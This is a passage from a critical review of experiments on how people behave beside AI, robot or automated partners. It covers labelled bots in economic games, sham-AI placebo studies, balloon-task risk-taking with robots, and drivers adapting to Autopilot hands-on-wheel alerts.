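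*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used the same approach in a game about sharing money. Three people and a bot each received 100 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Some groups thought the bot was a fourth person, and others thought it was an AI.

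The 236 participants gave about the same amount under either label. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, put any difference at less than 5 tokens, but the researchers had not planned this test beforehand. They also describe the study's precision as if participants were independent, although they played in only about 80 groups of three, whose members saw the same totals and reacted to one another.

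Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth player had given. A bot that gave everything raised each player's income by 37.5 tokens a round compared with a bot that gave nothing, but this had little effect on what people contributed. A label is unlikely to matter much when people can hardly notice what the labelled player does. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing whether labels matter when players can see what the AI does.

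### Bidding against a person or a machine

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated the effect of how an opponent was described from the effect of the actual opponent, without deceiving anyone. Their 1,395 participants formed 1,033 pairs, some with another participant and some with one of two AI agents. Both agents had learned from the bids of 206 human pairs. One imitated typical play, while the other gave more weight to successful choices.

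Some participants read that their opponent was a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained to play optimally or just "an AI". Others read that it was equally likely to be either of two types, or were told nothing about it. Every description was true, but several could apply to the same kind of opponent, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the opponent itself.

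Each pair played 30 rounds of an auction for 100 points. A click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest bid. Only the player who was behind could concede. The higher bidder won the prize, but both players paid their final bids. A player who had bid 95 against 100 would lose 95 points by conceding, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faced the same choice, so bids could climb well past the value of the prize.

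The median price was about 56 points when participants knew nothing about their opponent, who was human. The table shows how different descriptions and opponents changed both the price and how quickly participants answered an opponent's bid.

| | Change in median price | Change in response speed |
|---|---|---|
| Told of a possible or certain human | +6.7 points (p = 0.021) | 4.3% faster (p = 0.67) |
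| Told of a possible or certain optimal AI | −8.8 points (p = 0.013) | 3.9% faster (p = 0.61) |
| Told of a possible or certain imitating AI | +0.3 points (p = 0.93) | Not significant |
| Told of "an AI" | −3.2 points (p = 0.28) | Not significant |
| Faced the imitating AI | −9.3 points (p = 0.016) | 14.7% slower (p = 0.08) |
| Faced the optimising AI | −9.3 points (p = 0.004) | 21.3% slower (p = 0.014) |

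The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead. People made about 0.6 more of these raises per round if they had read about a human, and about 0.7 fewer if they had read about an optimal AI. They answered rivals' bids about as often whichever description they had read. This unplanned analysis suggests that descriptions influence the moves people make unprompted more than their reactions.

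The evidence that descriptions leave response speed unchanged is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the human description runs from 14% slower to 27% faster, which almost includes an effect as large as that of facing the imitating agent. People probably responded more slowly to the agents more because of the agents' pace than because the agents were artificial. The agents took a median of 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 seconds for human opponents, and people may have slowed down to match them.

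The agents' rules also explain part of how people bid against them. Participants raised their own leading bids about 10 more times per round against an agent than against a person. The agents never conceded when they were only one step behind, so participants could win only by raising again while ahead, and they may simply have learned to do that.

The labels seem to have affected behaviour even though they didn't convince everyone. After the last round, 61% of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human guessed that it had been an AI. They may have changed their minds during the game, or the description may have influenced how they approached it regardless of what they believed. A description's effect on behaviour is therefore not always due to belief.

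The timing of the sessions is another weakness. Everyone in a session read the same description. The session with the definite human description came first, in February 2026, while every session that mentioned an optimal AI ran from 19 to 22 March. If the people who signed up in March bid more cautiously for some other reason, the difference between the two descriptions' effects would look larger than it is.

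The effects on opponents may not carry over to partners, because people may have different reasons for doing less. They might give up early against a very strong opponent to avoid a loss, but leave more of the work to a very strong partner because they are relying on its help. The auction does show that people can respond differently to "an AI" and "an AI trained to play optimally", so both descriptions are worth testing in shared tasks.

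### A crew with a hidden expert

The largest changes in behaviour come from a Wizard of Oz study in which the partner's conduct varied. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had crews of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One pilot controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third speed. Ten crews had three participants. In 12 others, two participants flew with "Alice", whom the experimenters introduced as an advanced AI that could talk with them. Alice was in fact an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

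All-human crews passed more rings in total than crews with Alice (p = 0.0001). The two groups did about equally well on easy rings (p = 0.44), but all-human crews did better on intermediate rings (p = 0.027) and hard ones (p = 0.049). Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm as the task becomes more difficult.

The order of the rings could produce the same pattern. Each run had five easy rings, then five intermediate and five hard ones. It ended when the craft hit or missed a ring, so a crew reached the hard rings only after passing the first ten. Suppose one crew has a 95% chance of passing each ring and another has a 93% chance, whatever the ring's size. On average, they would pass 4.3 and 4.0 of the first five rings, but 2.6 and 2.0 of the last five.

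The reported statistics are also hard to reconcile. The F statistic, which compares the difference between the two kinds of crew with the variation within each kind, is 23.3 for the total score but only 0.6, 5.7 and 4.4 for the three levels. If the total is the sum of the level scores, its F can exceed 10.7, the sum of the three levels' F statistics, only if crews that did well at one level tended to do badly at another. That is unlikely in a game where crews must pass early rings to reach later ones.

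Both steering pilots pressed their controls much more often with Alice (p < 0.0001 for each), although Alice pressed hers about as often as human speed pilots did (p = 0.74). Qin and colleagues call this overcompensation and suggest that the pilots were making up for what they saw as the AI's weaknesses, but the press counts don't show why the pilots pressed more. Alice's control of the craft's speed could also explain the difference. If an expert flies faster than a beginner, the other two pilots have less time between rings and may need to correct their course more often, whatever they believe about the expert.

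Crews with Alice spoke less often (p = 0.048) and for less time (p = 0.015) than all-human crews. Part of this drop came from the experimenter, who spoke as Alice, the speed pilot. The speed pilot was the only one of the three roles to speak significantly less often (p = 0.046). The participants' own speech changed less clearly. The left-right pilots talked for less time (p = 0.030), but the difference for the up-down pilots was not significant (p = 0.062).

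When the steering pilots flew with Alice, their pupils were larger throughout the four seconds around each ring. In all-human crews, pupils widened as the craft approached a ring, narrowed just before it passed through and widened again afterwards. This pattern was much flatter with Alice. Qin and colleagues interpret the larger pupils as a sign of greater arousal, but more frequent steering could also raise arousal. The pilots' trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, but the performance gap did not close.

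The experiment doesn't show that belief alone caused any of these changes, because Alice's expertise changed along with the label. She also used a monitor and keyboard, while participants used headsets and hand controllers. The researchers ran the all-human crews first and then recruited new people for the crews with Alice, so assignment to the two conditions was not random. Dropouts and technical faults left 10 of the 23 all-human crews in the analysis, compared with 12 of the 13 crews with Alice.

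The label may not explain the crews' lower scores, even though an expert should have raised them. Someone can be skilled at the controls and still fit in poorly with two beginners, and an expert who flies consistently may adjust less to a struggling crew than another beginner would. *Teaming with AI*, by Qin and Sajda, reports that all-human crews performed better when a model could predict one member's actions from the others' behaviour and bodily signals. This supports the view that coordination matters as well as individual skill, but it does not show whether Alice was hard to predict.

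Introducing the same expert to half of the crews as an AI and to the other half as a human in another room would separate the effect of the label from the effect of expertise. Demir, McNeese and Cooke made this kind of comparison in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, telling two crew members that their pilot was either a "synthetic" agent or a human teammate somewhere else. Ordinary participants can also serve as the supposed AI. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams, some of whose members believed that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. Their accounts of the teamwork differed in later interviews. This removes the trained expert, but teammates may still behave differently when others treat them as machines.

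### When there is no AI at all

A placebo is a sham treatment that works through people's expectations. In placebo studies of AI, the supposed AI does nothing, so its behaviour can't vary. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments with a sham AI that supposedly adapted a task to the user. People rated their own performance higher with it, but they did no better.

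Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, tested whether a sham AI makes people take more risks. Participants wore a cap that recorded brain activity. The experimenters told them an AI would use the recordings to play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. No sounds played, and participants believed the system was off in half of the rounds. The analysis covers 27 people.

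In each round, participants briefly saw 27 cards face up before the computer turned them face down and shuffled them too fast to follow. Participants could then turn over as many cards as they liked. Most cards won 10 or 30 points, but one or three cards lost 250 or 750 points. The study measured risk-taking by the number of cards participants turned over.

Participants expected to score 480 points with the system and 347 without it, but they did not clearly take more risk. Based on the model's estimate, they turned over about 0.8 more cards when they thought the system was on, with a plausible range from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. Villa and colleagues dismiss any difference as smaller than one card, but they seem to overlook that, because of how they coded the two conditions, the difference is twice the coefficient they report. Although the study found no direct effect, it was too small to rule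 out a modest one.

The paper's claim about risk depends on individual expectations. The more people expected to gain from the system, the more extra cards they turned over when they thought it was on. But the experimenters did not assign these expectations, so people who expected more may also have differed in other ways. Adding expectations to the statistical model also did not improve its predictions. A press release carried by Newswise nevertheless reported that participants took more risk as soon as they believed an AI was helping them.

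Turning over more cards may not mean that people were more willing to take risks. People who think they can follow the cards have good reason to believe that each choice is safer. The game was also rigged so that the losing cards came last in 13 of every 20 rounds. When there was one losing card, participants turned over an average of 22.6 cards in the rounds that were not rigged to lose. With a win of 10 points and a loss of 250, nobody would gain on average by turning over more than one card if the odds were fair. The rigging may have taught people that turning over many cards was safe whether the system was on or off.

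Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested a sham AI in a task where people identified letters that flashed for a twentieth of a second. Half of the participants read that the AI improved performance, and half read that it worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone did the task both with the supposed AI on and with it off. With it on, people were slightly faster (604 against 611 milliseconds) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%), whichever description they had read.

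The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then responds, so a wider boundary means waiting for more evidence. With the sham AI, people gathered evidence faster but set slightly wider boundaries, which suggests a little more caution. Kloft and colleagues had expected a positive description to make people quicker and less careful.

This is weak evidence that a sham AI improves performance. The difference of 7 milliseconds is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the differences between individuals, so a simple comparison of each person's two averages would not distinguish it from chance. The researchers' model estimated the difference with much less uncertainty, but it allowed only for differences in people's overall speed, not in how the sham AI affected them. Their follow-up study of 90 people repeated only the questions about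 expectations. Most expectations stayed positive even after people read that the AI made performance worse.

A sham AI also had no significant effect on how people used a computer mouse. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary mouse. In one condition, they believed that AI was predicting and correcting their movements, and in another that it was also using signals from their body. The experimenters measured throughput, which combines speed and accuracy and is roughly a target's difficulty divided by the time taken to reach it. Difficulty in bits is log₂(2D/W), where D is the target's distance and W its width. For example, a target 1 centimetre wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 5 bits, so reaching it in 0.9 seconds gives a throughput of about 5.6 bits per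 second.

| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Errors | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Students expected to do much better with either AI, and some later described the predictive version as smoother or faster, but only the expectations differed significantly. The results are compatible with those of Kloft and colleagues, because people were about 1% faster with the sham AI in the letter task and throughput was up to 1% higher with the sham mouse. An effect this small would be hard to detect in either study and would make little practical difference.

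### Where the label matters

Labels have their clearest effect on what people expect. People expected an AI to help even when it did nothing, and sometimes after reading that it would do harm. Their reliance may not change along with their expectations. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how far they followed its advice.

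People's speed seems to depend more on what the partner does than on what they believe it is. Their speed barely changed when the same responses were attributed to a person or a computer, but bidders slowed down when their opponents were slower. In the sharing game, contributions followed the group's behaviour and not the bot's label. The sharp changes beside Alice seem to contradict these results, but they may not be due to her label alone, because her conduct and the people she flew with also differed.

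The auction remains the best evidence that a description can change people's behaviour even when the other player acts the same way. The description may have worked because it told people how the machine would play, not just that it was a machine. The drumming experiment by McEllin and colleagues used human partners, but it supports this explanation because people's effort depended partly on whether they thought an unadaptive partner could hear them. Beliefs about what a partner can do may therefore influence people more than beliefs about whether it is a person or a machine.

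## Experiments on risk-taking beside a robot or an automated partner

Most experiments on whether an artificial partner changes how much risk people take use the balloon task, which Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002. Each pump, usually a single key press, adds money to a temporary bank. The player can collect it at any point and move on to the next balloon, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. A robot or computer can give advice, play alongside the person or do the pumping itself.

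### When to stop pumping

In a widely used version, the burst point is equally likely to be any pump from the 1st to the 128th. The chance of a burst is therefore 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the next if the balloon survives, and so on. Someone who plans to stop after k pumps, at a penny each, can expect to earn this many pence per balloon:

k × (128 − k) / 128

Here k is the money at stake, and (128 − k) / 128 is the chance that the balloon survives that long.

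| Planned pumps | Chance of collecting | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 16.9p |
| 40 | 69% | 27.5p |
| 50 | 61% | 30.5p |
| 64 | 50% | 32.0p |
| 80 | 38% | 30.0p |
| 100 | 22% | 21.9p |

The best plan is to stop after 64 pumps. With 63 pence in the bank, one more pump has a 64 in 65 chance of adding a penny and a 1 in 65 chance of losing the 63 pence, so it is just worth making. At 64 pence, another pump is no longer worth the risk. Players usually don't know the rule, and most stop well before 64. A partner may therefore increase their earnings by making them bolder, or reduce them by making them more cautious.

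The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Researchers leave out burst balloons because a burst stops players before they choose to stop. But as *A Bayesian Method for Measuring Risk Taking* (2021) points out, a burst still shows that the player wanted to pump at least that many times. Leaving out these balloons biases the score, because the balloons on which a player takes the most risk are the most likely to burst.

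If a player plans 40 pumps on half the balloons and 80 on the other half, the average plan is 60 pumps. About 69% of the 40-pump balloons survive but only 38% of the 80-pump ones, so the average for unburst balloons is 54. This bias tends to grow as more balloons burst, which can make bold and cautious groups look more alike. Counting every pump on every balloon has a similar problem, because bursts cut many attempts short. A player who doubles the plan from 40 pumps to 80 makes only 63% more pumps. The 2021 paper instead estimates players' intentions from all the balloons, treating the number of pumps before each burst as a lower limit on what the player intended.

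### Robots that encourage or discourage

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) had 180 students each inflate 30 balloons under the 128-pump rule and keep what they earned. A third played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. With the remaining third, Pepper also urged the students on, making remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a balloon burst or a student stopped before 50 pumps.

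Students with the encouraging robot made 23% more pumps, burst 38% more balloons and earned 20% more than students who played alone. The silent robot made almost no difference. Students who played alone pumped less after a burst than before it, while those with the encouraging robot did not. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the encouragement overrode what students had learned from the burst, and that this explains their higher earnings.

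The burst rule is a simpler explanation for the earnings. Someone who raised their planned pumps per balloon from 30 to 38 would make about 23% more pumps and earn about 17% more. The robot objected only when students stopped before 50 pumps, which is earlier than the best stopping point, so following its advice was usually a good idea.

The reported statistics overstate how certain the increase in pumps is. The analysis used a Poisson regression, which assumes that people in the same group differ only about as much as chance would make them. For an average of 1,200 pumps, that would mean a standard deviation of about 35, but in a similar experiment with adolescents it was 374. A follow-up by the same researchers allowed for this extra variation, and its margin of error for a similar comparison was about six times as large. With that margin, the 2021 increase would still be about 2.8 standard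 errors from zero. The difference in earnings, which the researchers tested in a more standard way, was also significant (p = 0.02).

The follow-up did not reproduce the effect of encouragement. Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the Rescue*, had 172 students play alone, with an encouraging Pepper robot or with a discouraging one. Students with the encouraging robot made about 4% fewer pumps than those who played alone, and the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 8%. Students with the discouraging robot, which made remarks such as "I think you are risking too much", made roughly 37% fewer pumps than those who played alone, burst 33% fewer balloons and earned 36% fewer points.

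The discouraging robot gave poor advice because it followed the same procedure as the encouraging one, so it often warned students about risk when they had just stopped before 50 pumps. Students who liked the robot more tended to pump less when it discouraged them, but they rated how much they liked it only after the game.

Adolescents responded to on-screen characters in much the same way. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023) had 113 adolescents, most aged about 17, play alone and with an avatar that looked like either a robot or a person. Encouragement made no difference; participants averaged 1,204 pumps alone and 1,202 with the avatar. Discouragement lowered the average from 1,158 pumps to 1,042, and the average gain from 404 points to 303. The robot and human avatars had similar effects.

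Discouragement worked in both experiments that tested it, while encouragement worked in only one of three. The payment may explain part of the difference. Students earned a penny per pump in 2021 but raffle tickets for £10 vouchers in the follow-up, so they had less reason to follow a robot that urged them to win more. The robot also often spoke when students were already collecting their money, so it could influence only later balloons.

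Gummerum and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the groups may have differed from the start. Students who played alone rated themselves as more willing to take risks than those with either robot. But the students gave these ratings after the game, and in 2021 those who had played alone also gave the highest ratings, so playing beside a robot may have changed how students saw themselves.

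### Following random advice

People also follow a robot whose advice is random. In Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues (2024), *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, 62 people each inflated 30 balloons alone and then 30 with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The researchers told them that NAO would learn their style of play in the first game and help them in the second. In the second game, they had to ask NAO for advice before they could collect their points. It then suggested at random that they inflate the balloon further or stop.

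Participants pumped more after a suggestion to inflate than after a suggestion to stop (p < 0.001). Afterwards, 42% thought the robot's predictions had been accurate, and another 27% thought them partly accurate.

The experiment mainly tested whether people follow a robot more if they have customised it. Everyone chose a robot's name, voice, lights and decorations, but half then received a standard robot after a staged fault. Those who kept their own robot felt more ownership of it, but they followed its advice and inflated the balloons about as much as the others did.

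They did take longer to act when their robot suggested stopping, which Ahmed and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper thought. But the robot's speech may have caused the delay, because response times were measured from when participants asked for help and so included the time the robot took to answer. Those who kept their own robot had also chosen how fast it talked, so some of them may have just been waiting for a slower voice.

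The average number of pumps differed significantly between the game played alone and the game with the robot. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the robot, but everyone played alone first. Practice could have had the same effect, especially since players could learn that the burst points clustered around 16 pumps. Having to ask for help before collecting also changed the game. To separate these causes, half the participants would need to play with the robot first, or another group would need to play both games alone.

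### Playing with an AI, a robot or another person

A partner may affect risk-taking without giving any advice. In *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 100 people did the balloon task alone, with an AI partner and with a human partner. They took the most risk alone, less with the AI and least with the human. People also took more risk with the AI than with a human in a second experiment, where each of 151 people had only one kind of partner, and in a third with 199 people.

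The paper's title is true only when the AI is compared with a human partner. Working with the AI made people more cautious than playing alone did, and this is the relevant comparison for a company that gives an AI assistant to people who had been working alone.

Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio (2026) found in *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* that people took more risk in an adapted balloon task when they played with or against a NAO robot than when they played alone. Those who competed against the robot had fewer bursts and higher scores, while those who collaborated with it took more risk without a similar gain. Competitors also more often used a nearly optimal strategy that depended on what the robot did.

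Competition can change the best point to stop. If an opponent has already collected 30 points and only the winner benefits, stopping at 25 guarantees a loss, even if it would be sensible for someone playing alone. Players may therefore change their number of pumps more because of the contest's rules than because their attitude to risk has changed. This doesn't explain the extra risk people take when collaborating.

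### When the computer pumps

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 56 students inflated some balloons by hand and let a computer inflate others. By hand, they pressed one key for each pump and the space bar to stop. With automatic inflation, they pressed a key once to begin, and the computer then pumped every 0.3 seconds until they pressed the space bar or the balloon burst. The 55 students included in the analysis averaged 16.97 pumps by hand and 14.81 with the computer on balloons that did not burst (p < 0.001).

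When players pumped the balloon by hand, it stayed the same size while they hesitated, but the computer kept pumping until they pressed a key to stop it. Players stopped the computer after fewer pumps than they made by hand, whereas slowness or passivity alone would have led to more. They may have been allowing for their own reaction time, and a safety margin of about 0.65 seconds would account for the whole difference.

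The result therefore doesn't show that automation itself made people more cautious. An experiment would separate the two explanations if the computer pumped only while the player held down a key, because doing nothing would again stop the balloon from inflating.

Balloons in this experiment burst between the 2nd and 45th pumps. If every point in that range was equally likely, the best plan was to stop after 22 or 23 pumps, so people stopped too early in both conditions. On that assumption, they would have earned about 6% less per balloon with the computer than by hand. The paper also reports significantly more bursts by hand (24.0 against 19.6), but these figures are unreliable because their standard deviations, 83 and 74, are impossible when each person inflated only 60 balloons.

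In the second experiment, the computer inflated every balloon at ten pumps a second, and 43 students stopped it by pressing the space bar. Only the way inflation began varied. After each balloon, students rated how much control they had felt.

| Automation level | How inflation began | Average pumps | Felt control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | By itself, after 2 or 4 seconds | 20.5 | 3.8 |
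| Medium | Student pressed a set key at a set time | 21.2 | 4.1 |
| Low | Student pressed a set key at any time | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| None | Student chose the key and the time | No significant difference from any other level | 5.1 |

Chen and Zhang conclude that higher automation makes people take less risk by lowering their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. But students' sense of agency was clearly highest without automation, and they did not pump significantly more at that level. The other differences in pumping also amount to very little time. At ten pumps a second, the gap between high and low automation is about an eighth of a second.

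The third experiment added a warning that flashed when a balloon had reached 45% to 55% of its capacity. The warning appeared on 80%, 50% or 20% of balloons, and the 51 students saw this reliability level before each balloon. They averaged 37.4 pumps at 80% reliability, 34.6 at 50% and 32.5 at 20%. Chen and Zhang interpret this as people taking more risks when automation is more reliable, which would resemble risk compensation in driving, where people respond to a safety feature by driving less carefully.

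However, the warning also indicated roughly when the balloon would burst. If it flashed at pump 30, the balloon had a capacity of 55 to 66 pumps, so a student who knew the rule could safely make 54. Without a warning, the best plan was to stop at about 40 pumps, by which point a third of the balloons would have burst. With a warning on every balloon, a student could collect about 45 pumps' worth on average without any bursts. Students had only three practice balloons, but even a rough idea of the rule would have justified pumping more after a warning. The number of bursts did not differ significantly between reliability levels, which suggests that students used the warnings as information and did not simply become bolder.

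### Testing responsibility as a cause

The computer gave no advice in Chen and Zhang's first two experiments, so encouragement can't explain their results. Geng and colleagues propose that people feel more responsible for the outcome with an AI partner than with a human one, and that feeling responsible makes them take more risk. They support this with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a condition's effect that passes through a measured feeling from the rest.

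In Geng and colleagues' third experiment, having an AI partner instead of a human one raised risk-taking by 0.42 on a standardised scale. The effect fell to 0.26 when they added felt responsibility to the model. In this analysis, felt responsibility accounts for the other 0.16, or about 38% of the effect.

Such an analysis cannot prove that responsibility caused the change, because the researchers decided who had an AI partner but not how responsible each person felt. Suppose an AI partner makes people feel more responsible and less worried about letting someone down, but only the worry affects how much they pump. If people who feel more responsible also tend to worry less, the analysis would attribute the effect of worry to responsibility. Responsibility would also wrongly appear to be a cause if taking risks made people feel responsible afterwards.

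The last experiment is a better test because participants rated their responsibility after learning whether they had succeeded or failed and before choosing again. After success, they felt more responsible with an AI partner than with a human one, but after failure there was no significant difference. If responsibility were the main reason for the extra risk, most of it should have disappeared after failure.

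The AI partner's overall effect on risk was 0.34 and did not depend significantly on success or failure. Responsibility accounted for an estimated 0.08 of this effect after success and 0.01 after failure. It may contribute, but something else must explain most of the difference between AI and human partners.

People may have been more cautious with a human than with an AI because they worried more that a person would lose money or blame them. That wouldn't easily explain why they were also more cautious with the AI than when alone. High expectations of the AI don't explain this either, since they should have made people bolder, and the earlier experiment with a sham AI found no clear direct effect on risk.

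### Testing the sense of agency

Evidence that the sense of agency affects risk-taking comes from experiments as well as mediation analyses. Chen and Zhang describe a balloon experiment by Damen (2019) in which people took more risk when they saw the result of each pump immediately than when it was delayed. Karsh and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect even when people did not notice the delay. These experiments directly changed the link between action and effect, but a delay can also change the rhythm of the game.

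Chen and Zhang's mediation analyses are weaker because students rated their control after they knew what had happened to the balloon, so a large gain may have made them feel more in control. The analyses also pooled unburst balloons from all students as if each balloon were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are and mixes differences between people with changes in the same person. Even in these analyses, felt control explained only about a fifth of the effect in the warning experiment, leaving most of it to other causes, such as the information in the warnings.

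Sharing a task with a virtual partner can reduce people's sense of control. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports two online experiments by Le, Burke and Bayliss, with 123 and 102 people. A shape grew on the screen, and participants had to press a key to stop it before it turned red, which would lose them many points. In some rounds, they had a partner called Bobby, a smiling digital face that could also stop the shape but did so only when it became dangerously large.

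People felt less in control when Bobby could act. In the second experiment, Bobby sometimes only watched, and people then felt as much in control as when they were alone. This fits Hanoch and colleagues' study, in which the silent robot had no effect. A partner may change how people feel about their own actions only if it can influence the outcome.

People reported less control when Bobby could act, but they showed stronger temporal binding, an indirect measure of agency. Temporal binding is the tendency to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter than it is, and researchers often treat it as a sign of agency. The two measures would lead to opposite predictions about how a partner affects risk-taking, so "less sense of agency" is too vague to predict the effect.

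These experiments do not establish that reduced control makes people more careful. A person who feels less in control might stop the shape early, or might let it grow and rely on Bobby to stop it. That reliance could be mistaken for a greater willingness to take risks. Comparing how large people let the shape grow with and without Bobby would help, especially if some of them knew that Bobby sometimes failed to act.

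### Why the studies disagree

The studies use similar games to make very different comparisons.

| Study | Partner's role | Comparison | Effect on risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoch and colleagues | Encouraged the player | Playing alone | More |
| Gummerum and colleagues | Encouraged or discouraged the player | Playing alone | No clear change with encouragement, less with discouragement |
| Di Dio and colleagues | Encouraged or discouraged the player | Playing alone | No clear change with encouragement, less with discouragement |
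| Geng and colleagues | Cooperated with the player | Playing alone | Less |
| Geng and colleagues | Cooperated with the player | Human partner | More |
| Wille and colleagues | Collaborated or competed | Playing alone | More |
| Chen and Zhang | Did the pumping | Pumping by hand | Less |

The findings disagree partly because the studies use different baselines. People can take more risks with an AI partner than with a human one, but still fewer than they would alone. Differences in the partner's role explain some of the remaining disagreement. Advice can give people information about the game, while a machine that pumps changes how quickly they must decide.

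Geng and colleagues and Wille and colleagues both compared playing with a machine to playing alone, so the choice of comparison doesn't explain why their results conflict. The results may differ because a physical robot affects people differently from an AI partner, or because Wille and colleagues adapted the game. Testing both kinds of partner under the same rules would show which difference matters.

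Risk-taking could also depend on whose money is at stake. In the experiments by Hanoch and colleagues and by Chen and Zhang, players risked their own earnings. Ahmed and colleagues gave everyone the same £5 voucher, so players lost only points after a burst. People who share their winnings with a partner have to consider the partner's losses too, and perhaps the partner's opinion of them.

### Compromising with a partner

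The best data on how people share a risk come from pairs of humans. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with 764 people who had played the same game in an earlier study by Deng, Garg and Mobbs. The people played online with human strangers, according to Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*. The AI agents played only with other AI agents, so the 2026 paper has no data on people with AI partners.

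Players chose one of nine numbered locations. Higher numbers offered larger rewards but a greater chance of capture by a predator. Each player first played 120 rounds alone. In another 60 rounds, both members of a pair chose a location, the game moved them to the midpoint between their choices, and they shared the reward or loss equally.

On average, people took about as much risk in pairs (mean choice 4.85) as in the second half of the solo rounds (4.94). But cautious players moved towards riskier locations and bold players towards safer ones, so a study that reported only the average would miss the partner's influence. The same could happen in the balloon task if people could see how bold their partner was, since a cautious partner and a bold one might shift people's risk-taking in opposite directions.

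People also claimed more credit for rewards than blame for captures, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who had chosen riskier locations than their partner accepted more of the blame after a capture. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, an earlier version of the human study, reports that these biases in credit and blame predicted how much individuals compromised. This supports the idea that people think about blame when they share a risk with another person, but not the idea that they think about it less when the partner is an AI.

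The AI agents, all based on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, also moved towards their partners' preferences on average. People tended to respond to their partner's last move, meeting a concession with one of their own, but the agents showed no detectable response of this kind. A person paired with such an agent might make concessions and get none in return. People in the drumming experiment by McEllin and colleagues made less effort for a partner who failed to adapt, so a person might also stop compromising with the agent. Okada and colleagues leave open how mixed human-AI pairs would behave.

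## Drivers and pedestrians beside automated vehicles

Players in the balloon task risked pennies or points, but a driver who relies too much on an automated car can die. People also drive these cars for weeks or years, so researchers can detect changes that they would miss in an hour in a laboratory. However, they have much less control over road studies. Drivers decide for themselves when to switch the automation on, so they use it on different roads and in different traffic than when they drive without it. Cameras may show where drivers look, but researchers cannot tell from the footage what the drivers notice.

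Sharing control with a car's automation is very different from encountering an automated vehicle as another driver or a pedestrian. The road data below mostly concern drivers sharing control with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible.

### Learning how long the alerts allow

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot measured force on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was holding it. If it detected too little, it displayed a silent instruction to turn the wheel slightly. After up to 15 seconds, the car added warning tones. If the driver still did nothing, it slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

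| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

Drivers triggered more alerts as the weeks passed but let fewer escalate. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do other things before the consequences became unpleasant. Around silent alerts, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share spent looking at the car's display fell by 8 points, so the total time looking away from the road hardly changed. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second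 sooner after an alert ended.

Silent alerts ended about 0.4 seconds sooner in week 4, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long as before to put one back. The paper's claim that people learned to respond faster is therefore only partly right. Drivers may have become more efficient at triggering the sensor, which also responded to a nudge from a knee or a turn of a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. In a 2026 article from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, Gershon calls such actions "check behaviors", meaning brief glances or touches that prevent an alert without fully restoring attention.

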